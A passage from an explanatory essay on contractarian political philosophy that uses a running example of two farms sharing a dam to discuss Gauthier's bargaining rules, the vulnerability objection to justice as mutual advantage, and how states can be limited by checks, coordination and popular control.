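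The two rules can give different results if one party has less to gain. Suppose the downstream farm can't use more than 40. Nash's rule still gives the farms 70 and 30, because the limit only rules out divisions that the rule would not have chosen. Under Gauthier's rule, the downstream farmer can hope to gain 40 and the upstream farmer 60, so the upstream farm gets 76 and the downstream farm 24, and each gives up 40 per cent of its possible gain. The downstream farmer gets less because she can use less, and it is hard to see why she should think that fair.

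Gauthier later stopped treating the problem as a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 2013 that rational people look for outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Among these they should choose the one in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible, a rule he called maximin proportionate gain. This rule gives the farms the same division as before, since giving up 40 per cent of a possible gain means keeping 60 per cent. But the justification is different, because the farmers now accept the division as cooperators who don't want to waste a benefit, not as bargainers who have each pushed as hard as they could. The Foole can object that this is not what he meant by being rational.

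### Does it pay to be trustworthy?

Gauthier still had to explain why the upstream farmer should keep to the agreement at night. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits him most, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating, and looks after herself with everyone else.

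Many philosophers had said that egoism defeats itself, because a group of egoists does worse than a group of cooperators. Gauthier thought this argument too quick, because each egoist does the best he can and is let down by the other egoists' choices. But an egoist's character also affects which opportunities he gets. If other people can tell that he would cheat, they will not cooperate with him. The constrained maximiser gives up some gains that the egoist would take, and in return gets opportunities that the egoist is never offered. Gauthier thought the argument would hold even for people who knew that they would face such a choice only once in their lives, so it does not depend on her earning a reputation and profiting from it later.

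Mintoff sets out the simplest version, in which everyone can see what everyone else is like. Suppose half the farmers in a large valley are constrained maximisers and the payoffs are those of the upstream farm. A constrained maximiser gets 70 with other constrained maximisers and 40 with straightforward maximisers, or 55 on average. A straightforward maximiser always gets 40.

People can't always tell whom to trust, so in *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier allowed for mistakes. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them trusts a straightforward maximiser who then cheats her. In his sample payoffs, a successful cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Each person gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does.

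Both kinds of people can count on 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 with probability rp and loses 1/3 with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains another 2/3 with probability rq. So being trustworthy pays better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

The ratio on the left compares successful recognition with being cheated. The table gives the value the ratio must exceed, first with Gauthier's payoffs and then with the two farms' payoffs, where being cheated does less harm.

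| Share of constrained maximisers | Gauthier's sample payoffs | The farms' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4. With Gauthier's payoffs, trustworthy people do better than the others once they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half, they average 0.43 and the others average 0.40. If they make up a fifth, they average 0.33 and the others average 0.36, so a self-interested person among them would do better to stop being trustworthy. Gauthier expected cooperators to get better at recognising one another because they have so much to gain by it. Cheats have just as much to gain by getting better at disguise, and he accepted that the outcome is an empirical question.

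The reasoning itself also has problems. Mintoff points out that if I will cooperate only if I expect you to, and you will cooperate only if you expect me to, we may both wait forever, even if each of us knows exactly what the other is like. We could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some other sign, such as being ready to return a favour one has already received.

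Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning applies to one newcomer joining a population of people who follow fixed rules, but not to a population of rational people who are all choosing what kind of person to be. Even if it is rational to become trustworthy, it may not be rational to act that way afterwards. If a pill made people honest, the Foole might take it to win his neighbours' trust. He would then keep his word, but he could still say that each time he did so, he was suffering a side effect of the pill. Gauthier replies that anyone who has chosen to be a cooperator has stopped being an egoist, and that this choice was "the egoist's last act as an egoist". This explains why a cooperator will keep her word, but the Foole wanted a reason to keep his when he could break it undetected.

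### Insisting on a fair share

Justice requires more than keeping agreements, since people can keep very unfair ones. Gauthier therefore wanted cooperators to refuse any deal that gives them less than a fair share, because otherwise greedy people would learn to demand more. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) discusses an objection to this by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman. Suppose some farmers in the valley always keep their word but deal only with people who will give them most of the gains. Anyone who refuses them loses business, while everybody benefits because refusals discourage greed. Each farmer would therefore like the others to do the refusing, which creates another prisoner's dilemma. In Koons's illustration, two people get 2 each if both refuse and 1 each if both give in, but if only one gives in, she gets 3 and the other gets 0.

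Koons proposes a stricter boycott, in which fair-minded people refuse to deal with the greedy, with anyone who deals with the greedy, with anyone who deals with those people, and so on. If both people in the illustration join the boycott, they now get 3 each, and one who drops out gets only 1. But if both give in, they get 2 each, and neither can do better by starting a boycott alone, so a society could get stuck with everyone giving in. Koons also notes that there are infinitely many such dispositions, one for every idea of what is fair. The farmers in the valley could just as effectively boycott anybody who let a downstream farm have more than 10.

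Larger groups raise a further difficulty, because people can form coalitions. Suppose three equally strong farmers share a stream, and any two of them can build a dam worth 90 and shut out the third. If all three agree to take 30 each, two of them can exclude the third and take 45 each. The excluded farmer can then offer one of the others 50 to change sides, and keep 40. Even though the farmers are equally strong, some pair can always gain by abandoning whatever division they agree on.

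### Is a fair starting point already a moral one?

Gauthier's answer to Rawls depends on excluding threats of force before the bargaining begins. A critic can ask what entitles him to do that if morality is supposed to result from the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a prudential reason. If one side may use violence to get an agreement, the other side is no better off than it was without one, and has no security in what it was promised. That is a fair point, but it also applies to deals that people accept out of poverty. Gauthier's rules exclude "sign or I'll burn your barn" but allow "sign or do without the dam", though a family might go hungry either way.

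John Thrasher (2014) raises a related problem about symmetry, the assumption that parties in the same position should get the same. Suppose the farmers start from (10, 10). If the upstream farmer is convinced that his neighbour will insist on 55, he does better to accept 45 than to be left with 10. So self-interest alone allows 45 and 55, or 60 and 40, and symmetry is needed to single out 50 each. Thrasher argues that symmetry is a substantive assumption that contractarians can't derive from rationality. Johanna Thoma (2015) defends symmetry and thinks contractarians can derive it without moral premises if they are careful about which question they are asking. If Thrasher is right, something besides self-interest, such as a custom or a sense of fairness, must explain why even two equally powerful people divide the gains equally.

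Gauthier also assumed that his bargainers don't care about one another's welfare, so that morality would not depend on their affections. Donald Hubin objects that real people do care about each other, and may see no reason to honour a bargain made by imaginary people who don't. But if the bargain takes affection into account, people who care about others can end up with less. If the downstream farmer is fond of her neighbour and values a unit of water for him at a quarter of a unit for herself, her share under Nash's rule falls from 30 units to 20. Susan Dimock points out that this would hurt women in particular, since most cultures train girls to put other people first.

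### Letting the sticks stand

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan wanted to explain how people with no shared morality could come to have rights. He imagined people without law producing goods, stealing them and guarding them, until nobody could gain by changing how they divided their efforts. He took what each person then held as the starting point for a contract, even if the holdings were very unequal. Everyone could still gain by agreeing to disarm, because they would save the effort they put into weapons and guards, and the agreement would turn what they held into property. Buchanan accepted that if some were strong enough to subdue the rest, the contract might amount to slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than they needed to survive.

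On Buchanan's approach, the farmers bargain from (40, 0) even if the 40 depends on the sons and their sticks, and Nash's rule gives them 70 and 30. On Gauthier's, they start from (10, 10) and get 50 each. Both men worried about compliance. Buchanan thought the strong would not sign an agreement that gave them less than they could get by fighting. The upstream farmer could accept Gauthier's terms, since 50 is better than 40. But if the sticks had brought him 60, he would lose 10 by putting them down, and a man with no conscience would not do it. Gauthier thought the weak would abandon a coerced agreement as soon as they could. If the sons leave home, the downstream farmer has no reason to go on accepting 30. Buchanan also recognized this problem, and thought people would want to renegotiate when their rights no longer matched what they could expect to hold in a renewed struggle.

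### A minimum for everyone

Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) looks for a position between the two. Moehler thinks that people with shared moral ideals should use them. His contract is for people who disagree so deeply that they have no common principle, custom or judge to appeal to, and who would otherwise fight. He argues that if they are prudent and want peace, they will all accept one rule. Each side may pursue its interests only if its opponents can enter the settlement with at least a minimum standard of living, so far as the disputed goods allow, and the parties divide the rest according to bargaining power.

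Messina and Wiens make two objections. The first is that prudence does not single out this rule. Moehler's parties choose a principle without negotiating, and he compares his own with only two others, one giving everything to the first party and one giving everything to the second. But suppose both farmers expect to follow a rule that always gives him 55 and her 45. Neither would gain by abandoning it, since they would then fall back to (40, 0), and the same is true of countless other divisions. If their relative power is obvious to both, it may help them settle on one of these divisions, but so might a custom or a round number.

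Second, they argue that the stronger party has no reason to accept the minimum. If the downstream farmer needed only 8 to live on, Nash's rule would already give her 30, so she would have no reason to fight and he would have no reason to offer more. Suppose instead that she needs 48, enough for six people. On Messina and Wiens's interpretation, the farmers first set aside 48 for her and then apply Nash's rule to the remaining 52, with 40 as his fallback and 48 as hers. He ends up with 22, less than his fallback of 40, so he would rather have no dam. Messina and Wiens prove that the stronger party always prefers no agreement when Nash's rule would leave the weaker party below her minimum.

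Their proof depends on counting her 48 twice, once as water she already has and again as her fallback in the bargain over what is left. If we count it once, the farmers bargain from (40, 48) over the remaining 12 and end up with 46 and 54. He then does better by accepting Moehler's rule than by doing without the dam. But he would do better still with 70, and he has to give that up only if he believes she would refuse 30 and get nothing. A purely prudent person would not refuse it. Responders in the ultimatum game often refuse such offers, but they do so out of a sense of fairness, which Moehler's argument can't rely on.

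## What do rules based on mutual advantage give to those too weak to bargain?

The downstream farmer could bargain because her neighbour needed her help with the dam. Suppose he finds a way to build it alone, where she can't damage it. His fallback becomes the whole 100, and Nash's rule, which used to give her 30, gives her nothing. Her household still needs as much water, but he no longer has anything to gain or fear from her. If justice is a bargain among people who can help or harm one another, she has no claim on the dam. Philosophers call this the vulnerability objection.

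### Beyond the pale

Leading writers in this tradition accepted that justice does not protect those too weak to bargain. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry*, Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing and would keep their possessions only by our permission, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what we did.

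Hume said this was plainly our relation to animals. He added that Europeans in America had been tempted to think they stood in the same relation to the "Indians", and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Sugden (2019) finds it hard to know how Hume would show that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. On Hume's theory, whether they were unjust seems to depend on whether the people they robbed could fight back.

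In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He thought the old had earned their care through earlier work, but he saw a difficulty with people whose care would always require more than they could produce. He thought that talk of helping these people to lead productive lives concealed an issue nobody wanted to face.

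Barry thought that rules based on mutual advantage could be unjust even to people with some bargaining power. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* explains, he argued that an agreement can be stable, benefit both sides and still be unjust, because the weaker side may accept it only for lack of a better option. If the upstream farmer offered his neighbour one unit of water for guarding his dam every night, she might well gain by agreeing. If mutual gain is the only test of justice, there are no grounds for objecting to that agreement.

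### Sesha Kittay and the people who look after her

In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2003) describes Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha, then in her late twenties, loved music and pretty dresses and hugged her parents, but she would never walk, talk or read, and would always need others to wash, dress and feed her. Nussbaum holds that Sesha is a citizen, and that a society that fails to provide for her is unjust.

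Nussbaum directs most of her criticism at Rawls, who cared far more about fairness than Gauthier's bargainers do. Rawls's veil of ignorance doesn't answer the objection, because the parties behind it still know that they are able-bodied and "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". None of them has to consider that she might turn out to be Sesha, so they design the basic institutions without her and leave her needs for later. Rawls himself listed disability among the problems on which his theory might fail.

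Kittay added that a contract among independent adults is also unfair to carers. A woman who looks after a helpless child can't credibly threaten to stop, so she has little power in any bargain, and much of this work is unpaid. Such care is common. Nussbaum cites a 1998 estimate by the US Department of Labor that nearly one household in four was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty.

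A contractarian can account for many of the people who are too weak to bargain. Everyone is helpless when asleep, but sleepers wake up, and their neighbours then have to deal with them. People who break a leg usually recover, and old people were once useful to somebody. The hard case is a person like Sesha, who will always need more than she can give back in goods or services.

### Vanderschraaf's game

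Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections that critics often treat as one: that rules for mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that they do not guarantee protection, and that they probably won't provide it.

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, disputed the claim that rules based on mutual advantage cannot protect people too weak to bargain. He argued that his critics had assumed a Contribution Requirement, which gives a share of the benefits only to those who help produce them. He thought a theory of mutual advantage could do without this requirement. People who could contribute but refuse may forfeit their share, but that reason for exclusion doesn't apply to people who are unable to contribute.

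His later book, *Strategic Justice*, supports this with a game that Eriksson explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022). People play repeatedly in changing pairs, without knowing when the game will end. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, as in the ultimatum game. An inactive recipient has to take whatever the provider leaves, as in the dictator game. Roles change at random, and everyone who provides is sometimes an inactive recipient.

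The players treat anyone who has offered less than half to an innocent partner as guilty, and everyone else as innocent. Providers offer half to innocent recipients and nothing to guilty ones, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider.

If benefit rises with the square root of a person's share, half of a good worth 1 is worth 0.71. A provider who shares equally with an inactive partner then loses 0.29, and the partner gains 0.71. People who are the provider as often as they are the inactive partner gain from a rule of sharing, much as they would from insurance. Vanderschraaf calculated that even a provider whose partners were always inactive would gain from the rule if he was inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time, which is also the figure the square-root values give.

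An inactive partner can't retaliate against a provider who keeps everything, but is protected because other people punish the refusal. Suppose someone provides in half the rounds, and one in five of his partners is inactive. If he always shares, he gets 0.71 a round. If he once refuses an innocent partner, he gains 0.29 immediately, but from then on he gets nothing as a recipient, and active partners reject his offers. He can keep the good only when he meets an inactive partner, which brings in 0.10 a round on average. He therefore loses 0.61 in every later round, and refusing leaves him better off only if the chance of another round is below about one in three.

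The same rule can cover someone who is always inactive, such as Sesha. She has never made a mean offer, so she counts as innocent, and a provider who gives her nothing becomes guilty. This answers the complaint that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf even worried that without a Contribution Requirement his theory might cover too many beings, including embryos and some animals.

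The punishment is a little less reliable than it looks. Under the rules as Eriksson describes them, a recipient who accepts a generous offer from a guilty provider stays innocent, and she gives up half the good if she rejects it. A recipient who cared only about her own gains would be tempted to accept.

### Would the contributors do better without her?

Eriksson mainly objects that self-interested people who could set up this system would set up a slightly different one. We can see why from an older model of Sugden's, based on British workers who collected money for sick workmates before the welfare state. In the model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing and gets no help until he has paid in again. Sugden then adds some people who can never contribute but are always in good standing.

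Suppose twenty workers form a club to support each other when sick, and each is sick for one week in turn. Each week, every other worker who can contribute gives 1 to the sick worker, to whom it is worth 3 because he needs the money more. Two of the twenty can never contribute. Over twenty weeks, each contributor gives 19 and receives help worth 51 from the other seventeen contributors, so he gains 32. If the club excludes the two, he gives only 17 and still receives 51, so he gains 34. He would much rather include the two than have no club, but he gains most by excluding them.

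Vanderschraaf can point to the 32, and Eriksson to the other 2. Eriksson accepts that once people punish those who neglect the disabled, everyone has reason to help. But with suitable punishments, a group can sustain almost any behaviour, including a rule that shuts disabled people out. Vanderschraaf still has to explain why people who care only about themselves would choose to punish neglect. Such people might have to include everybody if they couldn't tell permanent from temporary disability, but usually they can. A model that shows only what is possible can't refute the complaint that mutual advantage probably won't protect the vulnerable.

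Other contractarians have argued that disabled people contribute more than critics suppose. Someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a town full of ramps, and Stephen Hawking did a great deal for physics. The philosopher Lawrence Becker proposed a social insurance scheme that would provide a dignified standard of care to anyone who needed it. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that people who have to trust their carers help spread trust, which makes cooperation easier for everybody.

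These replies cover many people, but each leaves some out. On a theory of mutual advantage, a ramp is worth building only if those who pay for it get back more than it costs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, healthy people have no selfish reason to pay the same insurance premiums as people who are already disabled, unless nobody can tell the two groups apart. Disabled people also differ as much as anyone in how trusting they are.

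Those too weak to bargain can get a little protection from people who care about them. Bob might refuse to deal with Jane unless she agrees to respect his dog Rosko, and parents could protect a disabled child in the same way. But Rosko's safety then depends on how useful Bob is to Jane, and most children outlive their parents. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) still found that none of the replies solved the problem.

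In *The silver bullet* (2022), von Platz objects that mutual advantage doesn't guarantee concern for the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game shows that mutual advantage can include such concern in some situations, but critics want equal basic concern for everybody in every situation. A convention that happens to include Sesha doesn't provide that. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage theorists can't offer this guarantee, and says they have to argue that it is too much to demand. Whether it is too much depends on what is being guaranteed. No moral theory can ensure that Sesha receives care, but a theory can make care something people owe her whatever the local convention is, and mutual advantage theory doesn't.

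### Is kindness enough?

Sugden agrees that the arrangement is not mutually advantageous, since a worker who can give aid would never bargain with one who can't, but he doesn't think this matters much. Once a club exists, its members can easily come to read its rule as requiring healthy workers to pay only if they can. They may also think it inhumane to turn away a workmate who can't pay through no fault of his own. Once they adopt the wider rule, each has a selfish reason to follow it, and they come to feel that they ought to.

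Sugden also denies that Hume's duties of humanity were optional. He reads Hume as holding that a father's duty to look after his children is as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Every British parish in Hume's day had a legal duty to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. Sugden wonders what calling the duty one of justice would add.

This is a believable account of how a group of workers might come to include people who can't contribute, and it partly answers the complaint that they probably wouldn't. But it relies on sympathy, which Gauthier wanted to do without. It also matters whether anybody can enforce the duty. A ratepayer in one of those parishes had to pay whether or not he felt kind. Hume's creatures would live well only while their masters stayed gentle, and Pettit would say that the masters dominated them even then.

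### When the strong make others weak

Nobody caused Sesha's weakness, but sometimes others take away people's bargaining power. Carole Pateman argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that men had implicitly agreed among themselves to keep power over women. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Charles Mills argued that white people had made a similar agreement to maintain white supremacy, sometimes openly but more often tacitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both describe a contract under which members value one another's lives above those of outsiders, deny outsiders effective political power, and regard themselves as more intelligent. Pateman later extended her account to colonists who took native peoples' land.

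Pateman called her account a "conjectural history", not a record of an actual meeting between men. She and Mills interpret things we know happened, including slavery, conquest and laws that kept property from women. On their reading, the people responsible often cooperated very well, keeping faith with one another and sharing gains taken from everybody else. Hume had similarly written that men, when united, were strong enough to maintain a "severe tyranny" over women, though he thought women's charms usually broke up the confederacy. His view was optimistic in 1751, when marriage gave an English husband most of his wife's movable property.

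A contractarian can reply that these agreements were irrational, because women and non-white people can contribute as much as anyone and everybody gains when more people cooperate. Gauthier thought his theory would help to expose arrangements that take advantage of people's affections. The reply works when exclusion wastes talent, but it is weaker against slavery, because slaveholders used enslaved people's labour while excluding them from the division of the gains. A planter who takes all of someone's labour by force and provides only food may well do better than one who has to pay wages. Gauthier's ban on gaining by making others worse off would rule this out, but the planter would ask why he should accept the ban.

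The history also suggests that exclusion may be part of why some people "cannot contribute." A society that keeps people out of schools and courts makes them less productive and less dangerous, and its rulers may then conclude that they have little to gain by including them. Pateman thinks contractarianism essentially permits domination. Mills thinks contract theory is worth saving if theorists begin with existing injustices and ask how to remove them, but his version assumes that people are moral equals, which makes him a contractualist.

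### A claim that nobody has to honour

A universalist can say that people owe Sesha care because of what happens to her without it. Her claim doesn't depend on her parents' love, the trust she inspires, or how much she has to offer. The universalist can also say that slaveholders wronged the people they enslaved, even those who had no means of resisting. A contractarian who brings in no prior moral rules can say only that the slaveholders were wasteful or were running a risk. In the valley, a contractualist would tell the upstream farmer that his neighbour's objection to going thirsty is as strong as it was before the farmer learned to build the dam alone.

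Sesha is harder to include in some universalist theories than in others. Gewirth's argument gives rights to agents, and Kant's test is meant for people who can reason about their maxims. Nussbaum objects that Rawls took this idea of a person from Kant, and she prefers to start from human beings as needy and sociable animals. Utilitarians have no difficulty including Sesha, because they count her pleasure and pain as much as anyone else's.

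But even a valid claim has to be enforced. If the downstream household has a right to 48 units of water and no means of stopping the upstream farmer, it gets whatever he chooses to release. Sesha can't go to court or join a strike, and when she is ill she can't tell anyone where it hurts. Somebody else has to press her claim, and that person may tire of it or die. People who already believe that Sesha counts morally could use Vanderschraaf's rule and treat anyone who neglects her as guilty. They would have to be strong enough to punish effectively, and willing to keep doing so for someone who can never help them in return.

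## Can a state keep the peace without becoming the party to fear?

Anyone strong enough to punish people for neglecting Sesha is also strong enough to harm her. The farmers would take the same risk by appointing a water magistrate with bailiffs. Hobbes thought they should take it, and that trying to limit the magistrate's power would only make things worse.

### Polecats and lions

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that a sovereign, whether a king or an assembly, must hold all the powers of government. Subjects make their covenant with one another and the sovereign promises them nothing, so they can never accuse him of breaking his word. Suppose the farmers write rules for their magistrate anyway. Somebody has to decide whether he has broken them. If he decides, the rules don't restrain him. If a board of inspectors can overrule him, the board is the true sovereign, and by Hobbes's reasoning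 the farmers then need a second board to watch the first, and so on without end.

Hobbes thought dividing power was just as hopeless. If the magistrate commands the bailiffs and a council controls their pay, a serious quarrel between the magistrate and the council can end only in a fight. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereign power. He admitted that a sovereign might treat people badly, but thought this was a small evil compared with civil war, and that a king would see the advantage of having prosperous subjects.

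John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that submitting to an absolute ruler exchanges many small dangers for a great one. People who do so because they fear their neighbours take care to avoid polecats and foxes, but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke thought it worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men. An absolute ruler and his subjects also have no common judge, so by Hobbes's own reasoning they remain in a state of nature with each other, and the ruler now has an army.

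Locke wanted governments to hold their power in trust, and the people to judge whether a government had betrayed that trust. Hobbes would have expected this to lead to endless rebellion, but Locke thought people put up with a great deal and rise only after "a long train of abuses".

Hobbes's case also depends on what we compare the sovereign with. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that people everywhere have local groups that help them get along with their neighbours, so the alternative to a well-organised state is never a war of each individual against all the rest. Every sovereign also needs soldiers and tax collectors, and before they risk anything for him, they will ask why he would keep his promises once he had won. A leader who lets a council of his supporters judge how he treats them can recruit more easily than one who answers to nobody, so some limits may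 make a ruler stronger.

### Setting ambition against ambition

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that to keep people safe, a state's offices must be arranged so that power checks power. He distinguished the powers of making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. If one person both makes and carries out the laws, he can pass a tyrannical law and enforce it tyrannically. If he also judges cases, people have no one else to appeal to.

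James Madison thought a state might keep the peace without becoming a threat itself if its departments could restrain one another. He had little faith in "parchment barriers", the written boundaries between one office and another. In *Federalist* 51 (1788) he argued that each department needs both the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for using them. The American constitution supplies the means. A president can veto a bill, and two-thirds of each house can override the veto. Congress controls public money and can remove a president or a judge, but it can't cut a sitting judge's salary.

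Madison relied on officials' ambition to limit power. An official who enjoys the powers of his office will defend them, even if he doesn't care about liberty, because he would lose them himself. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses. He hoped that the states and the federal government would also restrain each other. He still regarded elections as the main control on government, and the rest as "auxiliary precautions".

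This is a good answer to Hobbes's endless series of inspectors, because Madison's inspectors watch one another in a circle. Hobbes could still object that they might reach a deadlock. The political scientist Lisa Miller objects on different grounds, arguing in *Lisa Miller Replies* that the American system routinely stops the public from checking powerful people, in private life as well as in government. If the downstream farmer needs four offices to agree before she can stop her neighbour hoarding water, he can block her by winning over just one.

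Madison's argument also assumes that officials are more attached to their own office than to anyone in another branch. A legislator who owes his seat to the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by defending the legislature, and so have no motive to use his powers to resist.

### Why would a ruler respect the limits?

Even a determined legislature has no army, so someone else must punish a president who ignores its vote. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler faces two groups and can abuse one, both or neither. He loses his position only if both resist.

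Invented numbers for the farmers and their magistrate illustrate this. When the magistrate is honest, each farm has 50 a year and he earns a salary of 10. He can seize 20 from either farm, and resisting costs a farm 5. If both farms resist, he gets nothing and loses his post, but if only one does, he keeps what he took.

| What happens | Magistrate | Upstream farm | Downstream farm |
|---|---|---|---|
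| He takes nothing | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| He robs the downstream farm and nobody resists | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| He robs the downstream farm and only she resists | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| He robs the downstream farm and both resist | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| He robs both farms and nobody resists | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| He robs the downstream farm and gives the upstream farm half | 20 | 60 | 30 |

If the farmers face this situation only once, the upstream farmer won't help his neighbour, because he has 50 if he stays at home and 45 if he joins in. She knows this, so she gives in, and the magistrate can safely rob her.

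If the situation repeats every year, the upstream farmer also has to think about his own turn. Suppose the other farmer will help him in future only if he helps her now. Staying at home saves him 5 this year, but he can then expect to lose 20 in each later year. Helping is therefore in his interest if the chance of another year is better than one in five. If the magistrate expects both farmers to resist, he will take nothing. The limit on his power is then self-enforcing, because he gets 10 by respecting it and 0 by breaking it.

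But honest government is only one of the possible equilibria, meaning patterns in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. If each farmer expects the other to give in, both give in, and the magistrate robs them both every year. The magistrate can also rob one farmer and share the proceeds with the other. If he pays the upstream farmer half of what he takes from his neighbour, the upstream farmer gets 60 a year, more than he would have under an honest magistrate. As long as the upstream farmer trusts the magistrate to go on paying, he has no selfish reason to want a change. Weingast thought that citizens would find asymmetries like this hard to overcome by themselves.

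To resist together, the farmers must also agree on which acts are abuse. Suppose the magistrate takes 5 from each farm during a drought and says he needs it to repair the sluice. If one farmer thinks this is theft and the other thinks it is a tax, the first will resist alone and lose. With a clear rule, such as one that the magistrate may take nothing without both farmers' signatures, each farmer knows when to resist and when to expect the other to resist. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 contained rules of this kind, which made it illegal for the Crown to raise money or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

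A constitution can therefore help even though it can't enforce itself, but copying another country's may not change what citizens expect of one another. Weingast's later *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) describes two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor countries and countries in transition.

### Could the citizens themselves become the danger?

Weingast's magistrate is self-interested, but Pettit also worries about an honest one, because people who depend on his goodwill are not free. Pettit thinks a state can interfere with citizens without dominating them if they share control of it equally. For comparison, if I give you the key to my drinks cabinet and tell you to return it only at a day's notice, you don't dominate me by refusing me a drink tonight, because you are following my instructions. Citizens exercise their control by voting, and by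 being ready to protest, disobey and, in the last resort, revolt.

But I control the key in a way that no citizen controls the state. Pettit conceded in *Palmer on Republicanism* (Cato Unbound, 2010), an exchange with Tom Palmer, that collective control gives no individual this sort of control, and that his 1997 book had not dealt with the problem satisfactorily. The philosopher Niko Kolodny likewise argues that an equal but tiny share in a decision is not control over it. Kolodny thinks the real wrong in the relation between master and slave is subordination, the ranking of one person below another. On this view, a person can be subordinate because others have more influence or status than she does, even if none of them can interfere with her.

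Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises a more radical objection. Imagine a slave with three kind masters. Any two of them could overpower him, but none could do it alone. He does as he likes only because no two of them decide otherwise, and he would be wise to stay on good terms with them all. If one kind master dominates a slave, as Pettit insists, these three together seem to do so too. But everybody, even kings and generals, lives among people who could gang up on them.

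Pettit can't reply that a power doesn't count if people have to combine to use it, because citizens also have to combine to use their power over the government, as in a revolution. Simpson argues that if citizens can't combine, the state dominates everyone, but if they can, they are able to turn on any individual and so dominate everyone themselves. He concludes that a person can be free even though only other people's self-restraint protects her, and that a free society depends on civic virtue.

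Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could successfully attack her if they acted together. But even two who wanted to couldn't do so until each knew the other was willing and both had some idea of where and when to meet. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky, so most pairs of residents don't have the ability to attack her, only the potential to acquire it.

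*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) presents this reply as a game. Two people each want to stop a third from doing something, and can do so only if both join in. Suppose each loses 1 by joining and gains 3 if they succeed.

| | Second person joins | Second person stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First person joins | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| First person stays out | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

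Each person will join if they expect the other to join and stay out if they expect the other to stay out, even if success were worth 300. Ingham and Lovett say that a group has a real ability to interfere only if its members would act together whenever they cared enough. They call such a group a team and any other group a mere multitude, so only a team can dominate anyone.

They apply this to Simpson's example of a Dalit, a member of the group once called Untouchables, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. The villagers could easily stop him, but they have all come to reject the caste system. If each villager knows that the others reject it, one who changed his mind would expect no help, and the village is a multitude. If the villagers are known for enforcing caste rules together, the Dalit has reason to be afraid even on a day when everyone at the well happens to be tolerant.

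Citizens who want to resist a government have the same problem as the villagers, and as the farmers with their magistrate. A free society would make it easy for people to combine against an abusive ruler and hard for them to combine against a neighbour. Elections, courts and civic groups help people resist a ruler, and laws against violence help stop them from ganging up on a neighbour. Lovett and Pettit think this is possible, and that Simpson is wrong to treat all groups alike.

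This seems right about joggers but less reassuring about minorities. Lovett and Pettit describe a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where white customers could throw out a Black customer without planning anything, because each knew the others would help. A prejudiced majority that controls a parliament doesn't even need to break the law. Ingham and Lovett acknowledge that popular control does not remove discretion. Someone has to decide whether to outlaw gambling, for example, and if officials don't, majorities will. The Dalit is also safe for partly moral reasons, since the villagers expect one another to reject caste mainly because they do reject it.

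Anarchists share Pettit's hostility to domination but don't believe that any state could meet his standard.

### What if the officials are as bad as everyone else?

Christopher Freiman, who co-wrote the reply to Kavka about angels, makes a simpler objection in *Libertarianism, selfishness, and public goods* (The Volokh Conspiracy). He argues that people who act justly don't need a state, and people who act unjustly will also run the state unjustly. People who are too selfish to buy an electric car will be too selfish to study the candidates and vote for a carbon tax, since they can enjoy the cleaner air whether or not they voted for it. And politicians won't write laws to control the rich if the rich control them.

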